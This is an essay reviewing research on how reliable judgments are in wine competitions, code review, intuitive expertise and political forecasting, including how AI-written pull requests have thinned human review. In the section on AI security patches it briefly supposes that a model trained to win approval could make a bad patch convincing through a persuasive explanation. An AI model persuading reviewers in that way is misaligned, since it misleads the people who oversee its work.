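Research on judging wine covers two tasks that popular accounts often confuse. One is telling wines apart or identifying them, for example by grape. This task has a correct answer, and training seems to help a little. The other is scoring quality, where the closest thing to a correct answer is agreement between judgments.

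### The same wine, scored three times

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor from California, tested between 65 and 70 expert judges each year from 2005 to 2008 at a major American wine competition (Hodgson, 2008, *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*). Each panel of four judges received 30 glasses to taste as a set. Three of the glasses came from the same bottle, so differences between bottles could not explain differences in those three scores.

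Only about 10% of the judges consistently gave the identical glasses scores in the same medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, perhaps because an obvious fault, such as a smell of vinegar, is easy to notice each time.

A typical judge's scores for the same wine varied by about four points in either direction. According to the NZ Herald, around one judge in ten varied by only two. Their consistency does not seem to have been a lasting skill, because the most consistent judges in one year tended to be average in other years. A competition that kept only its most consistent judges would therefore mostly be selecting lucky ones.

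Hodgson accepts that some tasters have exceptional abilities when they work alone, but he told the NZ Herald that judging 100 wines at a sitting is "beyond human ability". If he is right, judges might be more consistent with fewer wines and more time for each. He measured judges' consistency by serving them the same wine more than once, but only under competition conditions. A competition would have to randomly assign judges to taste many wines or few to find out whether a lighter workload helps.

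Panels only partly solved the problem. In about half of them, the awards depended on differences between judges as well as on the wine. Pucilowski (2019), who has run the judging at the California State Fair, points out in *Observations on Wine Judging* that a panel can award a medal even when one judge wanted gold, one silver, one bronze and one no medal. He also says judges need courage to propose a gold in front of three colleagues, some of them very prestigious. Like two radiologists reading the same scan, wine judges give the most useful opinions if they record them before discussing them.

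### Why an inconsistent judge cannot be accurate

Suppose a judge scores 50 wines twice. The correlation between the two sets of scores is the judge's reliability, *R*. If each score combines a stable opinion of the wine with random error, *R* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the stable opinion. The correlation between the judge's scores and anything else, *Y*, is then:

*r*(score, *Y*) = *r*(stable opinion, *Y*) × √*R*

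A judge's scores can be compared with another measure, *Y*, such as another judge's scores, the wine's price, or its true quality, if such a thing exists. If the judge's scores have reliability *R*, their correlation with *Y* cannot exceed √*R*. A judge with a reliability of 0.5 can reach at most 0.71, even with perfect taste, and one with a reliability of 0.25 can reach at most 0.5. If *Y* is also unreliable, the limit falls to √(*R*₁ × *R*₂), where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the judge's scores and *Y*.

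In 2012 Robert Ashton reviewed studies of experienced wine judges. The average correlation was about 0.50 between a judge's repeated scores, and about 0.34 between the scores of different judges. Random error this large would limit the correlation between two judges to about 0.50 even if their underlying opinions were identical, so it explains much of their disagreement. Dividing 0.34 by 0.50 gives 0.68, a rough estimate of the correlation between their underlying opinions. Averaging many tastings by each judge would remove most of the random error, but the judges would still differ in taste or standards.

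In a 2008 study by Richard Gawel and Peter Godden, which UC Davis summarises, a judge counted as reliable if the best and worst wines kept their relative positions when the judge scored them again. This measure depends more on the order and spacing of the wines than on their exact scores. A judge who scored three wines 85, 88 and 91, then 88, 91 and 94, would be perfectly reliable but might award different medals the second time. Competitions with fixed medal thresholds therefore need judges who can also repeat their exact scores.

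High reliability doesn't guarantee accuracy. A judge who always gives the sweetest wine the top score will be very consistent, whether or not sweetness has anything to do with quality.

### Winning gold at one competition and nothing at another

*An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (Hodgson, 2009) compared results between competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47% won at least one gold medal. But 84% of those gold medal winners won nothing in at least one other competition.

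These percentages sound worse than they are, because a wine that enters many competitions has many chances both to win gold and to win nothing. Suppose each wine enters five competitions that award medals by lottery, with a 12% chance of gold and a 35% chance of no medal. About 47% of wines would win at least one gold, and 84% of those would also get no medal in at least one competition. The rates are invented, but the example shows that chance alone could produce figures like Hodgson's.

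A better test is whether a gold at one competition makes a gold at another more likely. Hodgson found that it did not. Strict and lenient competitions would award different numbers of golds, but if their judges recognised the same quality, their winners would still overlap more than chance predicts. In the judges' defence, wineries may only enter wines they think can win. The entries may then be so similar in quality that even judges who can easily tell good wine from bad would struggle to rank them.

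The organiser of the Los Angeles County Fair competition called the findings "hogwash", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*. *Quality Certification under Uncertainty* (De Nicolò and Dubois, 2025) cites a study in which wines that won medals at French competitions sold for 13% more.

De Nicolò and Dubois also compare the rules of five leading international competitions, which differ in what they award for the same score.

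| Competition | Medal for 90 points | Entries that win a medal |
|---|---|---|
| Decanter World Wine Awards | Silver | 82% |
| International Wine Challenge | Silver | 71% |
| International Wine & Spirit Competition | Gold | 83% |
| Mundus Vini | Gold | 30% |
| Concours Mondial de Bruxelles | Gold | 30% |

One proposed system adjusts each judge's scores for how harshly the judge marks and how widely those marks vary, then gives different medals only to wines whose scores differ by a statistically significant amount. When applied to data from a 2022 competition, it reduced the spread of the final scores. That reduction comes partly from the adjustment itself, though, and doesn't show that better wines won. Having two juries taste the same wines would show whether the new system awards medals more consistently.

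### Price and enjoyment

*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed about 6,000 ratings from 17 tastings in which neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew which wine was which. The 506 volunteers rated wines costing $1.65 to $150 a bottle as bad, okay, good or great.

People without wine training liked the more expensive wines slightly less. For a tenfold increase in price, the model predicts a rating about four points lower on a 100-point scale for untrained tasters, and about seven points higher for the 12% of tasters with some training, such as a sommelier course. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but the trained tasters' preference for expensive wine was only borderline significant (*p* ≈ 0.10). Price and training together explained about 0.5% of the variation in ratings.

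About four-fifths of the ratings were for wines costing between $6 and $15, so the study provides little evidence about whether a $150 bottle is better than a $15 one. It also cannot show that training changed anyone's taste, because people who already liked expensive wine may have been more likely to take a course. Price also isn't ground truth, so someone who prefers a cheaper wine has not made a mistake.

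Knowing a wine's price can change the experience of drinking it. Goldstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tasted the same wine with different price tags and found it more pleasant when they thought it cost more. The extra information changed their judgment but gave them no new evidence about the wine itself.

Long experience doesn't seem to make rankings of wine quality dependable. *Tastings at Tea Time* (Malkiel, 2024) describes the Princeton Wine Group, whose largely unchanged membership has held 244 blind tastings of 1,708 wines over almost 40 years. The members analysed their rankings statistically after each tasting. With one exception, they found no dependable differences between the wines, according to *Love is blind, especially when it comes to wine* (Axios, 2025).

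### Telling wines apart

In a triangle test, a taster receives three glasses, two of which contain the same wine, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing is right 33% of the time. Roman Weil used this test with pairs of wines whose prices differed roughly tenfold. According to a summary by Goldstein and colleagues, tasters picked the odd glass 41% of the time when the wines came from a good and a bad vintage, and 40% when they were a producer's reserve and regular bottlings.

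If some tasters can tell the difference and the rest guess, 41% accuracy means that only about 12% can tell. Weil also found that people who picked the right glass were about as likely to prefer the bad vintage as the good one. This is weaker evidence against shared taste than it appears, because most of those people had picked correctly by luck. Even if every taster who could tell the difference had preferred the good vintage, only about 64% of the people who picked the right glass would have preferred it.

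Practice can make people better at telling wines apart. In *Bias-free improvement in wine discrimination*, Owen et al. (1979) tested people three times on whether pairs of wines were the same or different, with two training sessions between the tests. As the title indicates, people improved, and not just by changing how readily they answered "different".

Naming a wine is harder, and training seems to help less. In *Does Blind Tasting Work?*, Capehart (2019) reanalysed data from Wang and Prešern's 2018 study of training and blind-tasting accuracy, and found only small effects. Even these estimates may be too high, because people with a talent for tasting may be more likely to start training and to continue.

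Experts do have some measurable advantages. *Exploring the Nature of Wine Expertise* compared 14 experts with 14 novices. The experts were better at recognising wine-related smells they had met earlier in the experiment, although their noses were no more sensitive and they were no better at naming smells. This kind of memory could help a winemaker notice that a barrel has changed since last month, which doesn't require scoring its quality out of 100.

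### White wine dyed red

The best-known wine experiment is often retold as proof that experts cannot tell red wine from white. Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001), who describe it in *The Color of Odors*, tested 54 undergraduates studying winemaking at the University of Bordeaux. It had two sessions, a week apart:

1. Each student smelled and tasted a white and a red Bordeaux, listed words for their smells, and said which of the two wines had each smell more strongly.
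2. The students received their own lists again, with the same white wine and a glass of it dyed red. For each word, they again had to choose the wine that had the smell more strongly.

In the second session, the students mostly described the dyed wine with words they had used for the red, such as raspberry or cherry, and the undyed wine with words they had used for the white. Colour influenced how they described smells.

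But the students had to assign every word to one glass or the other, so a student with "raspberry" on the list could not say that neither wine smelled of it. The most noticeable difference between the glasses was their colour. *How to transform the odor of a white wine into a red* (2022) also criticises this forced choice, and its experiment used ratings. The Bordeaux students did not score the wines for quality or have to decide whether the dyed wine was really red. Morrot and colleagues report that in other tests, people who could not see a wine identified it as red or white about 70% of the time. For an unbiased judge, that is a d′ of about 1.0, far better than the 0.2 typical of people judging lies.

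The dye may also have been slightly detectable. In 300 triangle tests with opaque glasses, people picked out the odd glass 120 times, compared with about 100 expected from guessing. Morrot and colleagues treated this as no significant difference, but guessing would produce 120 or more correct answers less than 1% of the time. People probably noticed the dye in about one test in ten, too rarely to explain the main result.

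### Checking scores that have no right answer

Two wine judges can disagree without either being wrong. One may love a sharp Riesling that the other finds unpleasant, and both may be reporting their own taste correctly. A buyer who shares the first judge's taste can learn something from that judge's scores that the panel's average would hide. But when a judge gives the same wine a bronze and then a gold within one flight, the scores are a poor guide even to that judge's own taste.

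Hodgson's method can also test people who score AI-written essays, advice or research plans, for which there is often no answer key. A developer can put the same answer into a rater's queue twice and compare the scores. Low reliability would show that the scores cannot closely track quality, however it is defined, but high reliability would not show whether raters are rewarding good answers or merely long ones. Raters are more likely to recognise an essay than a wine, and may repeat the score they remember, so the two copies should be weeks apart and surrounded by similar answers.

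## Reviewing computer code

In most software teams, a programmer who wants to change the shared code opens a pull request, a proposed change that shows which lines to add and remove. A colleague reads it, comments on anything that looks wrong, and either approves it or asks for another version. Researchers can plant defects in a program and count how many each reviewer finds, so code review, unlike wine judging, has a ground truth they can control.

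Understanding a change is different from finding a defect in it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked developers to review a program that converts ordinary numbers into other notations, including hexadecimal, which uses base 16. The researchers had changed the 16 to an 8. A reviewer could explain what that line was for and still miss the mistake. Conversely, someone who knows that an encryption method is obsolete can find a defect by spotting the method's name in a file they otherwise can't follow.

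Many of the problems that code reviewers report do not affect whether the program works. Tufano and colleagues modelled their planted defects on an earlier classification of issues that reviewers had found. In that classification, 77% of the issues, such as missing documentation, concerned how easy the code would be to maintain, and 23% concerned what the program did. A long list of comments is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer would have caught a serious bug.

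### Reading speed

In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. The speed of the review affected how many defects it removed, even after they allowed for differences in the developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or slower, which gives the reviewer at least 18 seconds a line, reviews found more than half the defects in the code.

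Effort here meant time per line, and the developers chose their own pace. They may have slowed down when a program looked suspicious, which would also make slow reviews look more productive. Reviewing one's own code is also an unusual case, because the author already understands the code but may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the defect.

Much of the popular advice on code review comes from SmartBear, a company that sells review software. It studied 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco over ten months, covering 3.2 million lines of code. In an article on CM Crossroads, the company recommends reviewing no more than 200 lines at once, or 400 at most, and no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

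These limits are based on defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines. A low density can mean that the reviewer missed many defects or that the code had few. Someone who skims 2,000 lines of routine code, for example, may report almost no defects because there are almost none to find. Large or fast reviews could therefore show low densities even if reviewers caught the same share of defects at every speed.

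SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* goes further and claims that spending 60 to 90 minutes on 200 to 400 lines should reveal 70% to 90% of the defects. A count of the defects reviewers found can't establish that percentage, because calculating it also requires the number they missed.

### Fatigue

SmartBear also advises stopping after about an hour. The article on CM Crossroads derives this from the other two limits: if nobody should review more than 400 lines at once, or faster than 400 lines an hour, then nobody should review for more than an hour. That doesn't follow, because someone who reads 400 lines at Kemerer and Paulk's recommended pace takes two hours and breaks neither limit.

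The article adds that performance in any demanding activity is generally known to fall after 60 to 90 minutes. This is plausible, but the article gives no figures for how detection changed during a session. A better test would plant defects in several files and give all the files to each reviewer in shuffled order, so that each defect came early for some reviewers and late for others. If detection fell towards the end, two one-hour sessions might find defects that one two-hour session would miss.

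### Experience with web security

In 2013 Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known flaws that an attacker could exploit. The flaws were of three common types, including SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form and the program runs it. None of the developers found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate.

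This comparison can't isolate the effect of experience, but it gives an employer little reason to rely on a reviewer's years in the job.

Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones. Some of the difference between developers may therefore be response bias, meaning that some are readier than others to report a vulnerability. Ranking reviewers only by the real vulnerabilities they find would then partly reward that readiness.

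*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports that Edmundson's team thought manual review could be impractical because several people may have to inspect the same code before one finds the vulnerability. Combining the reviewers' reports would also combine their false alarms, as it does when two radiologists read the same scan.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

Braz and colleagues ran an online experiment with 150 participants, most of them professional software engineers. Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which let people register for a web service. The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities:

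- If the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file.
- The program protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

Reviewers were randomly assigned to four groups. One group simply reviewed the code. The other three were told to look for security problems, and two of these also received a checklist. One checklist had 22 items, some of them irrelevant to this code, and the other had seven, all relevant.

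| | No security instruction | Instruction only | Instruction and long checklist | Instruction and short checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 33 | 41 | 35 | 41 |
| Found the password in the log | 3% | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Found the use of MD5 | 21% | 61% | 57% | 68% |

A sentence or two of instruction raised reviewers' chance of finding a vulnerability from 12% to 54%, averaged over the two flaws. That is a very large gain, about four and a half times. The paper describes instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The instruction doesn't fit neatly into any of the six kinds of effort, because it mainly redirected reviewers' existing attention.

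The instruction may work less well in everyday code review. Participants in an experiment who are told to look for security problems can guess that there are some to find. A reviewer who sees the same reminder above every pull request, and rarely finds a real flaw, may stop acting on it. People searching for security flaws might also miss more of the ordinary bugs, just as radiologists searching for nodules missed the gorilla. The experiment couldn't test this because the researchers had tried to remove every other problem from the code.

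Adding a checklist made no clear difference. For MD5, detection was seven percentage points higher with the short checklist than with the instruction alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 13 points lower to 28 points higher, so a moderately useful checklist could easily have produced these results.

Afterwards, the researchers showed participants both flaws and asked why they had missed them. Among reviewers who were not given the instruction, the most common explanation for missing the logged password, mentioned by nine people, was that they had been concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code. In the group given only the instruction, one person said this, and most of the others said they had overlooked the password or lacked the knowledge.

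The main reason participants gave for missing the problem with MD5 was lack of knowledge, with or without the instruction. One participant with a checklist had noticed that the program used MD5 and thought it was a good choice. An instruction can direct someone to the right line, but they still have to know what is wrong with it. People's explanations for their own mistakes are not always reliable, but these fit the results.

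Reviewers who took longer were more likely to find the logged password, but the link was weaker and not statistically significant for MD5. This may be because finding the logged password takes time, as a reviewer has to follow it from the database query into the error message and then into the log, while anyone who knows about MD5 can recognise it quickly. Participants chose how long to spend, so this is only weak evidence about what extra time would do.

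### An extra hour or a better instruction

These studies suggest that more time helps while a reviewer still has code to read or values to trace. After that, tiredness and missing knowledge seem to become the main limits, and telling the reviewer what to look for could help more than another hour of review. But only the evidence that instructions help comes from a randomised experiment, and none of the studies compared instructions with extra time.

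A trial could test the effects of time and instructions with four groups. Two groups would have 20 minutes and two would have an hour, and one group at each length would be told to look for security problems. The code should contain ordinary bugs as well as security flaws, and the researchers should count false reports. If missing knowledge limits reviewers, the extra 40 minutes should help them find the logged password much more than the use of MD5, unless they use the time to look MD5 up. A few people in the checklist groups did look it up, so extra time can help a reviewer more if they have a search engine and a reason to use it.

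### Twice as many changes to review

AI tools have made code much quicker to write, which leaves reviewers with more to read. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from about 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

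The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the number per reviewer doubled. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61. Reading twice as many changes, each about 1.7 times as long, at the same speed would take a reviewer roughly three and a half times as many hours.

The company mostly coped by using AI reviewers. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers may have read some of those carefully, so comments are only a rough measure of effort.

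Reviewers don't seem to have approved AI-written changes more readily than others. After the researchers adjusted for size, author and month, AI-labelled changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. But that time includes waiting, so the increase doesn't show that anyone read them more closely.

Open-source AI projects show a smaller difference. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzed 2,135 code repositories and found that someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may come mainly from a small number of very active people.

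### Why reverts miss defects

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly despite the thinner review. These reverts are easy to count, and a sharp increase would have been a bad sign. But the lack of an increase doesn't show that reviewers were catching as many defects as before.

A defect leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change. Developers often fix the faulty lines in a new pull request instead. A defect can also go unnoticed because the program still appears to work. The program in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, for example, would have registered users while writing some of their passwords to a log.

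Less careful reading can also let more faults through without changing the number of reverts. Suppose 20 faulty changes in every 1,000 get past review, and developers later notice and undo a quarter of them. That makes five reverts and leaves 15 faulty changes in the code. If reviewers become less careful, 30 might get through. If developers also understand the code less well and undo only one in six, there will still be five reverts, but 25 faulty changes will remain.

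He and colleagues also checked whether developers opened more bug fixes soon after merging AI-authored changes. They found no clear increase relative to new features, but they couldn't tell whether a fix touched the same lines as the AI-authored change. They treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and say that counts of reverts and follow-up fixes can miss defects, incidents and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The AI reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. The company could test this by planting harmless defects in a sample of pull requests and counting how many the AI reviewers and the people each caught.

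### Starting from an AI's review

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study of developers, 79% of respondents had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. That may help them follow what a change does, but it may not make them better at finding what is wrong with it.

Tufano and colleagues tested whether an AI's comments help people find defects. They had 29 developers review small programs with planted issues, sometimes from scratch, sometimes starting from a review by GPT-4, and sometimes starting from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written this last review themselves but presented it as automatically generated.

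| | From scratch | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the review provided | None provided | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Issues of any kind reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's review made the final reports longer, mostly by adding minor issues, but did not help reviewers find more of the planted issues. Reviewers kept 89% of its points on average and found few other planted issues themselves. They concentrated on the lines it mentioned, so their findings overlapped more. A team that uses several reviewers to catch each other's misses could lose some of that benefit by showing them all the same AI review first.

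The experiment was small, with 24 reviews in each condition, so GPT-4's help could be modestly beneficial or modestly harmful. For an issue that people would find half the time on their own, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of finding it with GPT-4's help runs from about 33% to 66%.

Even the complete review saved no measurable time, because people still had to read each comment and check it against the code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which showing reviewers AI-made patches increased the time they spent looking at a change by 5.5%.

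GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a newer model would probably list more of the planted issues. People who kept its comments would then find more too, as they did with the complete review. But that improvement would mostly reflect the AI's accuracy, and people would still have to look beyond its list to find the issues it missed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests newer AI reviewers, still cites this experiment as a warning against trusting them too much.

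Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own comments. This should keep the person's search independent, but it adds a second round of reading. None of the experiments described here tested that order, and none had people review AI-written code with known defects both with and without an AI reviewer.

### Patches labelled as human or AI

Being told who wrote the code can also affect a reviewer's verdict. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real vulnerabilities, each with two possible patches. Participants chose the better patch for each vulnerability. Both patches came from AI models and had passed the relevant tests. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one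 patch and an AI the other, and let them change their choice.

Most participants ignored the label about who wrote the code, but some switched to the patch that supposedly came from a person, and a few admitted that the label was why. The code had not changed and the label was false, so it could not have improved their judgment. A team that wants an unbiased verdict could hide the author's identity until the reviewer has recorded one. The team might still reasonably want to know which changes came from an AI when deciding how many people should read them.

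Participants also preferred patches that came with a clear explanation of how they fixed the vulnerability. A clear explanation makes a patch easier to check, but it can also make a bad patch more convincing, especially if the model was trained to win approval. Reviewers can guard against this by running tests or asking for a machine-checked proof, since the results don't depend on how persuasive the explanation is.

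## Finding out why a judgment has stopped improving

A trial may show that code reviewers find no more bugs in an hour than in 20 minutes, but it won't show why. The reviewers might be tired, they might not recognise that kind of bug, or the bug might be in a file they don't have. A break would help tired reviewers but not those who lack the file.

Five causes explain most of the plateaus in judging lies, AI-made media, medical images, wine and code. Several can affect the same task, so it is worth running more than one of these tests.

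| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The signal is missing or weak | Fit a formula to the same material, then give judges better material | The formula does little better than the judges, but better material helps them |
| Judges never learn whether they were right | Give a random half of the judges the correct answers during practice | That half does better on new items |
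| Judgments are noisy | Have judges unknowingly judge the same item twice | Their verdicts often change |
| Judges share an error | Count the wrong verdicts on each item | Most judges get some items wrong in the same way |
| Attention runs out | Shuffle the order of the items and vary the time limit | Accuracy falls late in a session or when time is short |

### A weak signal

Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied its successes in people such as firefighters. They expected to disagree about when to trust experts, but mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for skilled intuition. There must be valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to the truth, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the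 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under specific conditions.

Valid cues can exist without anyone being able to name them. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in intensive care units for newborns who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used the cues to train new nurses.

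Other tasks have almost no valid cues. Kahneman and Klein argue that if public information could predict a rise in a share price, buyers would already have pushed the price up. A trader who studies that information for another week should therefore gain very little.

A formula fitted to items with known answers and tested on new ones can help show whether judges are missing a useful signal. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared formulas with human judgment, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in eight. Their advantage seems to have come mainly from using weak cues consistently, and Kahneman and Klein know of no clear case in these studies where clinicians had missed a highly valid cue. But a formula can only use cues that someone has measured, and one built from the medical textbooks would have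 missed some of the signs the nurses used.

### More information and more confidence

When the signal is weak, people often ask for more information. The best-known experiment on whether this helps comes from a talk by Slovic (1973), *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. Eight experienced handicappers, who predict the results of horse races, looked at a list of 88 facts about each horse, such as its jockey's record. Each chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts he most wanted. They then predicted the results of 40 past races four times, with more of their chosen facts each time.

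Collins gives some of the results in *Additional information*. Each race had ten horses, so guessing would have picked 10% of the winners.

| Facts about each horse | Winners picked | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 17% | 24% |
| 40 | 17% | Over 30% |

The average hides some variation. According to the part of the talk reproduced in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), three handicappers became less accurate with more information, two improved and three stayed about the same. All eight became more confident. With more information, their rankings also changed more when they judged races a second time, so the extra facts seem to have added noise.

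Eight handicappers predicting 40 races made only 320 predictions at each level of information, too few to rule out an improvement of a few percentage points. They had also started with the five facts they considered most useful, so the later additions were facts they valued less. We can learn little from the experiment about how their predictions would change if they were given important new information, such as that the favourite was lame.

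Stuart Oskamp found a similar pattern in 1965. *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter in a book on analysis from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes his study. Thirty-two psychologists read a four-part case file about one man's life and answered 25 questions about his personality after each part. Their confidence rose strongly as they read, but their accuracy barely improved. All of them judged the same man, so a different case might have given a different result.

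Extra information can even reduce accuracy. Collins cites a 2007 experiment in which people predicted basketball results less accurately when they saw the teams' names as well as their performance statistics.

According to the CIA chapter, analysts become more confident but hardly more accurate when they get more detail about factors they have already considered, or facts about factors that barely affect the judgment. More accurate figures for the most important factors can help, as can a better understanding of which factors matter. A test for a weak signal should therefore give judges better material, such as phone records instead of a longer video.

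### No feedback

Even if valid cues exist, people may never learn them. Arkes and Kajdasz (2011), in *Intuitive Theories of Behavior*, describe a study of 198 physicians who estimated three measures of heart function before inserting a catheter to measure them. Their confidence had almost no relationship to their accuracy. More experienced physicians were more confident but no more accurate.

These physicians had seen catheter readings throughout their careers, but nobody had ever made them write down an estimate beforehand. Arkes and Kajdasz suggest that the physicians looked at each result and concluded they would have expected it. Judges can learn from their mistakes only if they notice them, so a feedback experiment should record each verdict before revealing the answer.

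People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that expert performance depends on the task as well as the person. Kahneman and Klein summarise which professions he placed on each side:

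| Experts did well | Experts did badly | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors | Stockbrokers | Nurses |
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists | Physicians |
| Chess masters, test pilots | Court judges, intelligence analysts | Auditors |
| Accountants, insurance analysts, photo interpreters | College admissions officers, personnel selectors | |

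Experts tended to do well when they judged things that stayed the same, faced similar problems repeatedly and received good feedback. For example, a laboratory can check an expert's judgment of what is in a soil sample. Experts tended to do badly when they predicted the behaviour of people, who may try to mislead them. A judge may learn that a defendant released on bail absconded, but never learns how the defendants held in jail would have behaved if released.

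The mixed column shows that a job title is a poor guide to skill. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. The comparison between professions is also rough, because some researchers compare experts with their colleagues and others compare them with the best available formula, which is usually harder to beat.

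### Training forecasters

In political forecasting, it can be hard to tell whether judgment has stopped improving because the signal is weak or because forecasters lack feedback. In a study published in 2005, Philip Tetlock asked 284 professionals about events such as the end of apartheid and the possible secession of Quebec. On long-term questions they did no better than untrained newspaper readers, according to Kahneman and Klein, who conclude that the task is impossible. But these experts also had little training in probability and little prompt feedback, so the study couldn't show whether those gaps or the task itself held them back.

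Canadian intelligence analysts did far better in a later study. Arkes and Kajdasz attribute this partly to the questions, which were about specific events in the coming year that the analysts had already been thinking about. Colleagues also checked the analysts' forecasts, and the analysts could later compare each forecast with what happened. Any of these differences could explain the better results.

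A US intelligence research agency then ran four forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. Tetlock and his colleagues entered a team called the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned some of its volunteers to a course lasting less than an hour. The course taught them, for example, to start with how often similar events had happened. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the average Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

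| Tournament | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Mellers (2014) found that training made forecasters better at telling likely events from unlikely ones (resolution) and at matching their confidence to how often they were right (calibration). The trained forecasters didn't improve by working longer. In the final tournament they reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting, compared with 4.1 for the untrained group, a difference that was not significant.

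Experience alone didn't help. In the second tournament, untrained forecasters who had taken part the year before scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third, the returning forecasters scored 0.36 and the newcomers 0.33. Everyone could see their own score and rank, so the tournaments tested the effect of training on people who were already getting feedback, not the effect of feedback by itself.

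Among these forecasters, those who put in more effort tended to be more accurate. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) lists time spent deliberating and frequent updating among the predictors of a good score. But the forecasters chose how long to deliberate and how often to update, so the extra effort may not be what made them more accurate.

### Noise

Serving the same wine twice is the simplest test for noise, and it needs no ground truth. When ground truth is available, researchers can also estimate how much the noise reduces accuracy. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, then applied the formula to new cases that the clinician also judged.

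The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula was fitted only to its clinician's verdicts, but it weighted the test results the same way every time. If a formula fitted to a reviewer's past verdicts is more accurate than that reviewer on new items, inconsistency is probably limiting the reviewer's accuracy.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) develops a way to separate noise from other causes of error and illustrates it with a coin example. Suppose someone flips a fair coin twice, and forecasters have to give the probability of two heads. With no other information, they should say 25%.

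- Information: a forecaster who sees the first flip will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. The forecasts vary, but they vary with the outcome.
- Noise: a forecaster who mistakes an unrelated flip for the first one will also say 50% or 0%, but those forecasts have nothing to do with the outcome.
- Bias: a forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is too high.

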